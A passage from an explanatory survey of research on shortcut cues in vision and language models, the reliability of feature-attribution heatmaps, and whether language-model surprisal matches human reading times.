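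Dan tested five relations, including whether one object is taller than another and whether two objects touch. For each, the obvious cue in the flat picture was right for exactly half of the statements. The shortcut gap is

gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong

A model that only followed the cue would have an overall accuracy of 50% and a gap of 100 points. These are the results for 600 statements of medium difficulty, with the models set to low reasoning effort:

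| Model | Accuracy from the picture | Gap, all relations | Gap, "would it fit?" | Accuracy from coordinates and exact definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7% | 21.3 | 32 | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 35.0 | 65 | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7% | 24.7 | 45 | 99.5% |

The models could reason about the relations once they had the layout (last column), so their main difficulty was recovering the layout from the picture. On "would it fit?" statements with a misleading cue, GPT-5.5 was right only 33% of the time, worse than guessing, and 57% of the time with high reasoning effort.

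Part of the overall gap has other causes. For two relations, the statements with misleading cues were also harder in other ways, for example because another object hid the point of contact. Without those relations, the gaps were 11.7, 27.2 and 20.6 points. Dan also didn't test people on these scenes, and people only partly correct for distance. When Claude Opus 5.5 drew the scenes from above, its maps corrected for depth about as much as people did in earlier studies of real scenes.

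Like grass in the cow example, the cues are usually helpful. For four of the relations, they gave the right answer 82% to 99% of the time when objects were placed at random.

Text in a photograph can also act as a cue. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) added misleading text to photographs and asked models where they were taken. When asked for the country, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o mini 56.8%. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, they noticed the conflict in only 35.2% and 13.9% of the altered photographs, respectively. These models, both now old, therefore often accepted an out-of-place sign that a person might find odd.

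The wording of a question can have a smaller effect of the same kind. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) showed models objects in the wrong colour and compared questions that named something with a typical colour to questions that didn't. Naming it made six models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture. The models still reported the colour shown in 64% to 79% of the clear pictures.

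*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) used text-only tests that changed the wording of questions on science, school mathematics and general knowledge but kept the task the same. Random changes lowered accuracy by 6.87% of its original value for GPT-5-nano, 12.60% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 35.68% for the small model Gemma-2-2B. These drops show that the models are sensitive to wording, but not which cues they relied on, and some random changes might confuse people too.

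An irrelevant detail is a clearer test, because a person who knows it is irrelevant can ignore it. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) cites earlier work in which irrelevant context lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems. Its own physics problems contain a detail that provably cannot affect the answer, so a model has no good reason to use it.

Language models can also answer correctly when a text has lost much of its meaning to people. To find out why models often keep much of their accuracy on such text, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns or shuffled the words in language-understanding tests, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another. They examined whether the models had memorised the tests, but experiments with eight large language models showed no link between exposure to a test and robustness to the damage.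 Their strongest evidence came from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. They conclude that the robustness comes from shortcuts in the familiar tests, so it reveals more about the tests than about the models.

### When a cue counts as a shortcut

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on what people want the model to do. In the experiment with stars and moons, nothing in the training pictures makes shape a better cue than position. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If the task were to find pasture, grass would be the right cue and cows would be the shortcut.

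A shortcut can carry real information even for the intended task. A brown shape in a distant field probably is a cow, and a doctor may reasonably consider how common pneumonia is at a particular hospital. The shortcut becomes a problem when the model gives the cue the same weight in a setting where it no longer predicts the right answer.

Some valid cues are hard or impossible for people to see, like the faint pixel patterns that helped networks recognise real photographs. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds could mistake it for a lampshade, while the networks recognised it, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body. A model that ignored every cue people miss would lose some correct answers. Useful cues also differ between fields. Burgert and colleagues found that models for ordinary photographs rely most on shape and models for medical images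 on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images rely more strongly on texture.

Once a model has failed, people can also easily attribute the failure to a shortcut, because some cue could explain almost any failure. The best evidence that a model relies on a shortcut comes from experiments that change how well the cue predicts the label in training and then measure whether the model's answers change, as with the repainted photographs, the pneumonia rates and the scanners.

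Knowing the shortcut is not always enough to correct for it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, rewrite an input so that only the suspected cue changes, then take a weighted average of the model's answers to the different versions. They prove that the right weights depend on the training distribution, and that in general nobody can work them out from the trained model and unlabelled inputs alone. In the cow example, someone with only the network and new photographs could swap the grass for sand and see the answer change, but could not tell how much it should have changed.

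## What do feature attributions show, and when do they mislead?

Before researchers can test whether a model relies on grass by swapping it for sand, they have to suspect that the grass matters. They often look for features to test with feature attribution, which gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a share of the responsibility for the model's output. For a picture, the shares form a heatmap whose brightest areas have the largest shares.

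Suppose a simple classifier scores pictures for "horse" with the formula

score = 1·body + 4·tag

A simple classifier could score how horse-like a photograph is by adding 1 point if it shows a horse's body and 4 points if it has a photographer's tag in the corner. A tagged photograph of a horse then scores 5, of which the tag supplies 80%. Without the tag it scores only 1, although a person sees the same horse. A tagged photograph of a car scores 4, so the classifier rates the car as more horse-like than the untagged horse.

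### Gradients, baselines and removal

The simplest attributions use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. In the horse formula, the gradients are 1 for the body and 4 for the tag. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives contributions of 1 and 4, which add up to the score.

Gradients can miss an input's contribution when the output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

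Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for missing information, such as a black picture. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the model's output, i is the part of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

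Removal-based attribution deletes or masks one part and measures how far the output falls:

importance of part i = F(x) − F(x without part i)

All of these methods give 1 and 4 for the tagged horse, because the body and the tag contribute independently. The methods can disagree when parts interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number. Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added, give each number half. Removal gives each number full credit, because the output falls to 0 without either one. Each result is correct under its method's definition of a contribution, so "the most important part" can depend on the method.

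### The photographer's tag

The horse formula simplifies a real case. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older design, the Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate on horses.

The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that had gone unnoticed.

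Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" answer but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show directly that the tag changes the answer.

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one at a time, so the researchers also developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

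1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Use the algorithm's measure of how well the groups separate to choose which ones a person should inspect.

SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. In one group, the heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the last two groups, one with upright pictures and one with wide pictures, they highlighted the tag.

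SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

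A person still has to decide which of SpRAy's groups are odd. SpRAy compares where heatmaps are bright, so it is probably better at finding cues in a fixed position, such as a corner tag, than cues that can appear anywhere.

### Fragments that keep the answer

Instead of giving every pixel a share, a researcher can look for a small set of pixels that is enough for the model's answer. In Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, this is a sufficient input subset: a minimal set of pixels S for which

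f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the model's probability for class c, x_S is the picture with everything outside S masked, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. To find one, the algorithm repeatedly masks whichever pixel lowers the confidence least. For larger pictures, a faster version uses gradients to mask many pixels at a time.

On CIFAR-10, the subsets of pixels that kept a model's confidence at 99% contained, on average, less than 5% of the image. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels on average to keep 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

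Carter and colleagues use "overinterpretation" for cases where a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people. They asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with only a selected 5% of the pixels left. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people on whole pictures. The networks were slightly more confident on those pixels alone than on the whole pictures.

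A network's confidence could be a quirk that has nothing to do with real photographs, as with some fooling images. To check, the researchers trained new networks on fragments alone and tested them on fragments of new pictures. These are the results for one design, ResNet18:

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
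| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |
| Whole | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |

The third row is the main evidence that the fragments contain patterns that also predict the label in new pictures, but it might overstate how much information they contain. The algorithm chose which pixels to keep based on the original network's answer, even in the test pictures, so a new network could have learned to recover that answer partly from the choice of pixels. The random fragments avoid this problem, and the 51.3% shows that even 5% of a picture carries a lot of information about its label.

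A fragment can also be enough for the model to classify a picture without being what the model used when given the whole picture. The same picture may contain several such fragments. The two search algorithms found different ones for CIFAR-10, with the faster version tending to select the edges. So a fragment in the sky doesn't prove that the network ignored the traffic light when both were visible.

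The fragments seem to matter for ordinary accuracy. Pictures that the networks misclassified had smaller sufficient subsets than pictures they classified correctly, even though the networks were less confident about them and lower confidence would normally make the subsets larger. Training and testing with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out made the subsets larger. It also raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones by about one point.

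### Questions cut to one or two words

The same thing happens with text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction. They repeatedly removed the word that attribution ranked least important, recalculating after each removal, for as long as the model's answer stayed the same.

One of their models answered questions about a passage. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across three tasks, the reduced inputs averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words, with little or no loss of confidence.

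For each task, the researchers then gave crowd workers 200 examples that the model had got right, with only the question or second sentence shortened. The passage, picture or first sentence was left complete.

| Task | People, original | People, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Does the second sentence follow? (It does) | 76.4% | 27.7% |
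| Does it follow? (It contradicts the first) | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Does it follow? (Neither) | 55.4% | 52.7% |

By design, the models were 100% accurate on the reduced examples. People had no clear preference between these examples and versions shortened by deleting random words.

One example is a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gives practice grounds for two teams, so a person needs the team's name to answer. But the algorithm removed "Broncos" first, and the model remained about 90% confident. The attribution was right, because the model's answer didn't depend on the name. Someone who saw only a heatmap of the full question might not notice that a word people need was dim.

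Attributions can also change abruptly. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. A heatmap is misleading here because it presents each word's contribution as fixed.

Feng and colleagues lessened the problem by training the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the average length of a reduced question about a passage rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. These were small models from 2018, so the results are weak evidence of how current language models respond to one-word questions.

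### Heatmaps of a network that has learned nothing

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

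Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which computes its heatmap from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the picture, failed. Its heatmaps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model. A person could easily mistake such a heatmap for a good explanation because it traces the outline of the object.

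With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, but which pixels counted for the label and which counted against it changed almost immediately. The outline remained partly because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the shape of the picture appears regardless of what the network has learned.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of the original test depends on the task. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A picture of a single object is presumably a poor test, because highlighting the object looks correct whether or not the method depends on the network. Guided backpropagation may therefore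 be more useful than the original test suggested, though passing an easier test does not explain why its maps changed so little in the original one when the weights were randomized.

### Cues that nobody has named

A heatmap is most valuable if it can reveal a cue that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps can do this by training networks to rely on a spurious cue. In one task, networks estimated bone maturity from hand X-rays, and a hospital tag appeared only on X-rays of children before puberty. Other networks learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on a cue if adding that cue to other pictures made the network assign more than 85% of them to the associated class. For a normal network, the limit was 10%.

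When the X-ray had a tag and the network relied on it, heatmaps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag (1 means identical). But heatmaps for normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a bright tag is only weak evidence that the network uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

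A heatmap cannot highlight the tag if none of the inspected pictures contains it. The researchers tested whether the heatmaps for such pictures would still look different enough to raise suspicion, and concluded that they would not.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who had not been warned about spurious cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only with a method that measures how much the classifier relies on a concept the user names in advance.

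*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The horse tag and the aeroplane padding support this, since nobody had named either cue beforehand. But unlike the people in the experiment, Lapuschkin and colleagues had pictures that contained the cue and could compare heatmaps across a whole collection. They also confirmed each suspicion by changing the pictures.

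### Removal creates a new kind of input

A picture with most of its pixels masked looks unlike the photographs the model was trained on. If the model's confidence falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the model may respond badly to large grey areas. Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as one reason for judging attribution methods by mathematical properties instead of by removal tests.

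Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures masked the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar form of the pictures rather than from lost information.

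Remove and retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by masking the pixels it ranks highest in both the training and the test pictures, then training a new network. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. On this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of a picture, were much better.

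*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls retraining one of the more defensible tests, but it takes so much computation that researchers have used it only at small scale. Another basic limitation is that the attributions explain the original network's answers, not the retrained network's. If two parts of the input carry the same information and the original network used only one, the retrained network can learn to use the other, which makes a correct attribution look wrong.

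A good ROAR score can also have little to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) masked half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any model. Retrained accuracy was 71.0% when the masked pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle, so ROAR would rate the rectangle as a much better attribution. The gap probably arises because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and a network can fill in scattered gaps. They also found that blurring a heatmap improved its average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to mask whole objects, so their advantage may partly come from the shape of their masks.

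Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when removing words lowers a particular trained model's confidence, the removal undoubtedly caused the drop. But the model never learned how to respond to masked text, so its response depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights. The resulting explanation partly reflects those factors, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

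Their remedy is to add a masked copy of each text to the training data, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the words kept. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, and the models became much more robust to masked text. Feng and colleagues trained models to be uncertain on reduced inputs, whereas this method lets the model learn how much the remaining words usually reveal about the label. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Few people who want to explain an existing model can meet the second condition, because they would have to retrain the model.

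### Attribution for language models

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own attributions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in a common test of these attributions. The test keeps each input word with a probability equal to its attribution score, then checks how far the model's predictions change. In a ten-word text, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about six words, and one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about two. The first method can look better simply because more of the text remains.

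Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. In their tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at finding words that were enough to preserve the prediction. Their own method did well at finding words whose removal changed the prediction. The revised test still blanks out whole words, so the model receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

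The same caution applies to *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), because its tests also relied on altering the input. In tests on two datasets using Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, its graphs beat simpler attributions in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

Attributions based on removing text can also mislead for large models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that removing source sentences may change little because a model can produce plausible text from memory. A small change therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use a sentence when it was there.

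Researchers can also attribute an output to features inside the model, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model, on a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative (*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, 2026). They compared attributions based on Shapley values with the effects of switching features off or strengthening them. Attributions computed for each example predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged ones did. They also seemed better at ranking features by importance, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was. An attribution can therefore correctly predict the direction of an effect without correctly predicting its size. Xie and Al-Moubayed argue that agreement between methods cannot replace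 intervening on the model.

### What a heatmap leaves out

Even a perfect attribution explains only the output it divides among the parts of the input. Suppose the tagged horse stands under a bright purple sky. The horse formula still gives 1 to the body, 4 to the tag and nothing to the sky. The sky doesn't affect the "horse" score, but a real network could still encode that the sky is odd in activations that don't influence the label. The tag's 80% share also doesn't show whether the tag is familiar to the model. Attribution can establish which parts of an input a model relied on, especially when someone confirms the result by changing those parts, but it can't establish whether the whole input was unusual to the model.

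An alternative is to attribute an OOD score instead of a label, but the result depends on which score is used. In the earlier example of two classes separated by the line *a* = 0, attributing the energy score at the point (2, 50) assigns zero to *b*, even though *b* is the only unusual feature of that point. Attributing the squared distance from the average of class B assigns the entire score to *b*.

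There is less work on explaining OOD scores than on explaining labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) mention earlier detectors that produce heatmaps, and propose a score that comes with its own explanation. For each label the network did not predict, they look for a small change to the activations that would make the network predict it. They average the sizes of these changes and divide by the input's distance from the training average. An input with a low score counts as unusual, and the changes show which other labels it was close to.

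In the two-class example, if we use the shortest possible change, a typical member of class B at (2, 0) scores 2/2 = 1. The point (2, 50) scores about 0.04, so the method flags it. The point (10, 0) is also far from all the training data, but it scores 10/10 = 1, the same as the typical member. The explanation would correctly show that (10, 0) is far from the other class, but it wouldn't show that the input is strange.

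## Are language models surprised by the same text as people?

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next, so it doesn't need an added score to flag strange input, as an image classifier does. The lower the probability it gave the word that actually comes next, the higher that word's surprisal. For people, researchers use reading time instead, since readers spend longer on words that are hard to predict. Comparing the two measures word by word shows where a text is unexpected to people, to a model or to both.

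### From probabilities to milliseconds

Surprisal theory, which the linguists John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that the effort of processing a word rises linearly with its surprisal. Measured in bits, surprisal rises by one each time the word's probability halves. Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the", "bowl" has a probability of 1/4, which is 2 bits of surprisal, and "piano" has a probability of 1/1024, which is 10 bits. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a reader should spend 16 milliseconds longer on "piano", apart from any effect of the words' length and frequency. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites this rate as an estimate for the model GPT-2.

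Researchers collect reading times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to reveal each word and hide the one before, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the gaze rests on each word. The researchers then fit a regression such as

reading time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × frequency + b₃ × surprisal

usually with the same terms for the previous word or two, because a hard word can also slow people down on the next one. They fit the regression with and without surprisal, and measure the gain:

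ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

A higher ΔLL means the model's probabilities explain reading times better. It doesn't mean the model's surprise is as large as people's, because b₃ is fitted to the reading times. Halving every surprisal would double b₃ and leave the fit unchanged.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analyzed six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. They found that reading time rose roughly in a straight line with surprisal, even among words with less than about a 2% chance. A rival view, that readers prepare likely words in advance and only the probability itself matters, predicts that those words should all take roughly the same time.

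Surprisal has a modest effect on reading time for most words. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* reports that reading time rose by about 2.1% for each standard deviation of surprisal, and that reading times for the most and least surprising words in its texts differed by about 118 milliseconds. The effect shrank when people did a memory task while reading, so a person's response to an unexpected word also depends on how much attention they have free.

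### Larger models fit reading times worse

Among earlier, smaller language models, those that predicted text better usually predicted reading times better too. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, which ranged from 124 million to 66 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials on an eye tracker. In every family and on both sets of texts, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and larger ones did steadily worse. One of the six trends, for GPT-2 on the stories, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Shain and colleagues also found that the smallest GPT-2 fitted reading times significantly better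 than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

The larger models' surprisal was too low mainly on nouns and adjectives, especially names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, while people tend to take longer to read a name than a common noun such as "singer". On the worst groups of words, the largest models' average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest models', or more than a fourfold difference in probability.

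Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, found that rare words explain why larger models fit human reading times worse. They tested four model families on four sets of reading times and sorted the words into five groups by frequency. Fit worsened with model size most steeply in the rarest group. They also followed the eight Pythia models through training. At first, learning to predict rare words improved the fit. After about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, further learning made it worse, especially for larger models. Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, had found that fit peaked at the same point. For comparison with those two billion tokens, Timkey and colleagues used a 100-million-word collection meant to approximate what a child hears and reads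 before adulthood.

Larger models also make more use of distant text. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose most for the larger models. Such a model can easily predict a surname that appeared a page earlier, even if a human reader has half forgotten it.

*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the trend remained after researchers removed the test texts from the training data. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the models had memorised those texts.

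The trend also appears in brain imaging. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested how well surprisal from 17 models predicted brain scans of 78 people listening to stories, and a second dataset from two experiments with eight and six readers. Surprisal from larger models fitted both datasets significantly worse. The result on the second dataset is weaker, because it lost significance when they averaged the scans across people. Other studies have found that larger models predict brain scans better, but they used the models' activations, which carry far more information than one probability per word.

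All these models are now old. Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger ones to fit substantially worse, which is plausible but an extrapolation.

### Simple statistics and early layers

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that ordinary reading depends on very simple predictions. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, and the bigram version uses only the previous word. In natural reading, the eyes usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, so the brain must plan the next eye movement before it has fully worked out how the previous words fit together. The predictions that guide the eyes are therefore probably often shallow.

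Michaelov and Levy compared eye-tracking reading times for 55 short passages with word-sequence counts from six large text collections. Counts of single words and two-word sequences matched the reading times best, and counts of longer sequences matched progressively worse. In the Pythia models, surprisal generally matched reading times best at the stage of training when it was most similar to n-gram surprisal. This is only a correlation, and the models learn many things around that stage, including how to predict rare words.

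Large models may still contain human-like predictions in their earlier layers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models. They applied each model's last step to the activations of each earlier layer, which gives the next-word probabilities the model would output if it stopped there. The table shows the gain in fit for some of their datasets. Higher numbers are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

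| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Last fifth of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper editorials, time the gaze first rests on a word | 16.49 | 10.44 |
| Ten stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 7.11 |
| The same ten stories, Maze task | 1.63 | 31.81 |
| Sentences from a 2010 experiment, self-paced reading | 7.37 | 15.75 |

In the Maze task, people choose between two possible next words, so they must work out how each word fits before moving on. Early layers fitted the fast measures better on the first two texts, and late layers fitted Maze far better. The last row is an exception, so the pattern depends on the text as well as the measure. Whether a large model is surprised by the same text as a person therefore depends partly on which layer and which human response a researcher chooses. The model's answers come from its last layer, so they aren't more humanlike just because an earlier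 layer matches readers' responses.

The layer at which a prediction settles may also affect how quickly people read a word. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, calculated the average depth at which a word's surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. In a four-layer model, a word whose surprisal drops by 6, 2, 0 and 0 bits has an average depth of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a word whose surprisal drops by 0, 0, 2 and 6 bits has an average depth of 0.81. Across ten models and 81,957 words from eight English datasets, people read late-settling words more slowly than equally surprising words that settled early. Including depth improved predictions of reading time only slightly, about a third as much as including the model's uncertainty about the next word. The improvement varied so much between datasets that the average across them was not significant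 (p = 0.37).

### Chinese readers

Two earlier studies found no reliable link between surprisal and reading times in Mandarin Chinese. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained five Chinese models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. Surprisal improved the fit on all three of their eye-tracking datasets, but the effect of size differed. These are the gains for total reading time, again comparable only within a row:

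| Text | Readers | 14 million | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 30 | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 98 | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 39 | 100 | 100 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia passages. The n-gram explanation also held for the news and encyclopedia texts but not clearly for the novel. The three datasets differ in both readers and genre, so it is hard to say which caused the difference. All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones might also start to do worse on the novel. The evidence for the trend in English is strong, but Zhu and colleagues show why a single dataset cannot establish it for another language.

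### Sentences that lead readers astray

Rare words and garden-path sentences surprise people more than they surprise large models. Garden-path sentences use common words but initially lead readers to a wrong interpretation. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", most readers first assume that the girl fed the lamb. At "remained", they have to reinterpret the sentence to mean that someone fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity.

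Timkey and colleagues used data from 2,000 people who read such sentences at their own pace. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the two words after it when the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was only about 4 bits higher. At 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but the actual delay was nearly 40 times as long.

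One possible cause is that a model can keep many interpretations of a sentence active at once, while a person keeps only a few. If the correct interpretation is among them, "remained" is less of a surprise. To test this, Timkey and colleagues trained 20 models that build explicit sentence structures, and limited each to keeping between 1 and 1,000 structures. The predicted delay was largest with small to intermediate limits and smallest with a limit of 1, where the models analysed even the clear sentences badly. But the predicted delay was always far smaller than the human one, even when the researchers removed every correct interpretation, so the number of interpretations explains little of the gap. Limits that brought garden-path predictions closer to human behaviour also tended to make predictions for ordinary sentences worse.

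The gap might exist because people do extra work that no next-word probability captures, such as going back to rebuild the sentence, or because current models have the wrong probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) support the second explanation in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. They trained GPT-2 further so that its surprisal matched people's reading times on garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 predicted 7%, 19% and 15% of the human delay on three types of garden-path sentence, measured one word after the critical one. Afterwards, it predicted 73%, 83% and 73%.

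The trained model also fitted reading times on ordinary text better, but it became worse at predicting the text, and its perplexity on one set of stories rose from 53 to 80. People slow down at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked", probably because they have to recall the reporter, but the best model captured only 22% of that delay.

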